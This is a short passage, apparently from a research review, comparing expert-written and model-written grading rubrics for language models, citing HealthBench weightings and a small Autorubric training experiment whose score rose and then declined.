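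Experts seem to have the clearest advantage in listing what an answer should avoid. Correctness and things to avoid received 8.6% of the weight in the mostly machine-generated rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics. Authorship may not explain the whole difference, because the two collections cover different prompts. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful ones requires anticipating how a model will fail, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

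Rubrics written by experts do not guarantee steady training. In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The model's average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined, although its answers did not become steadily longer.
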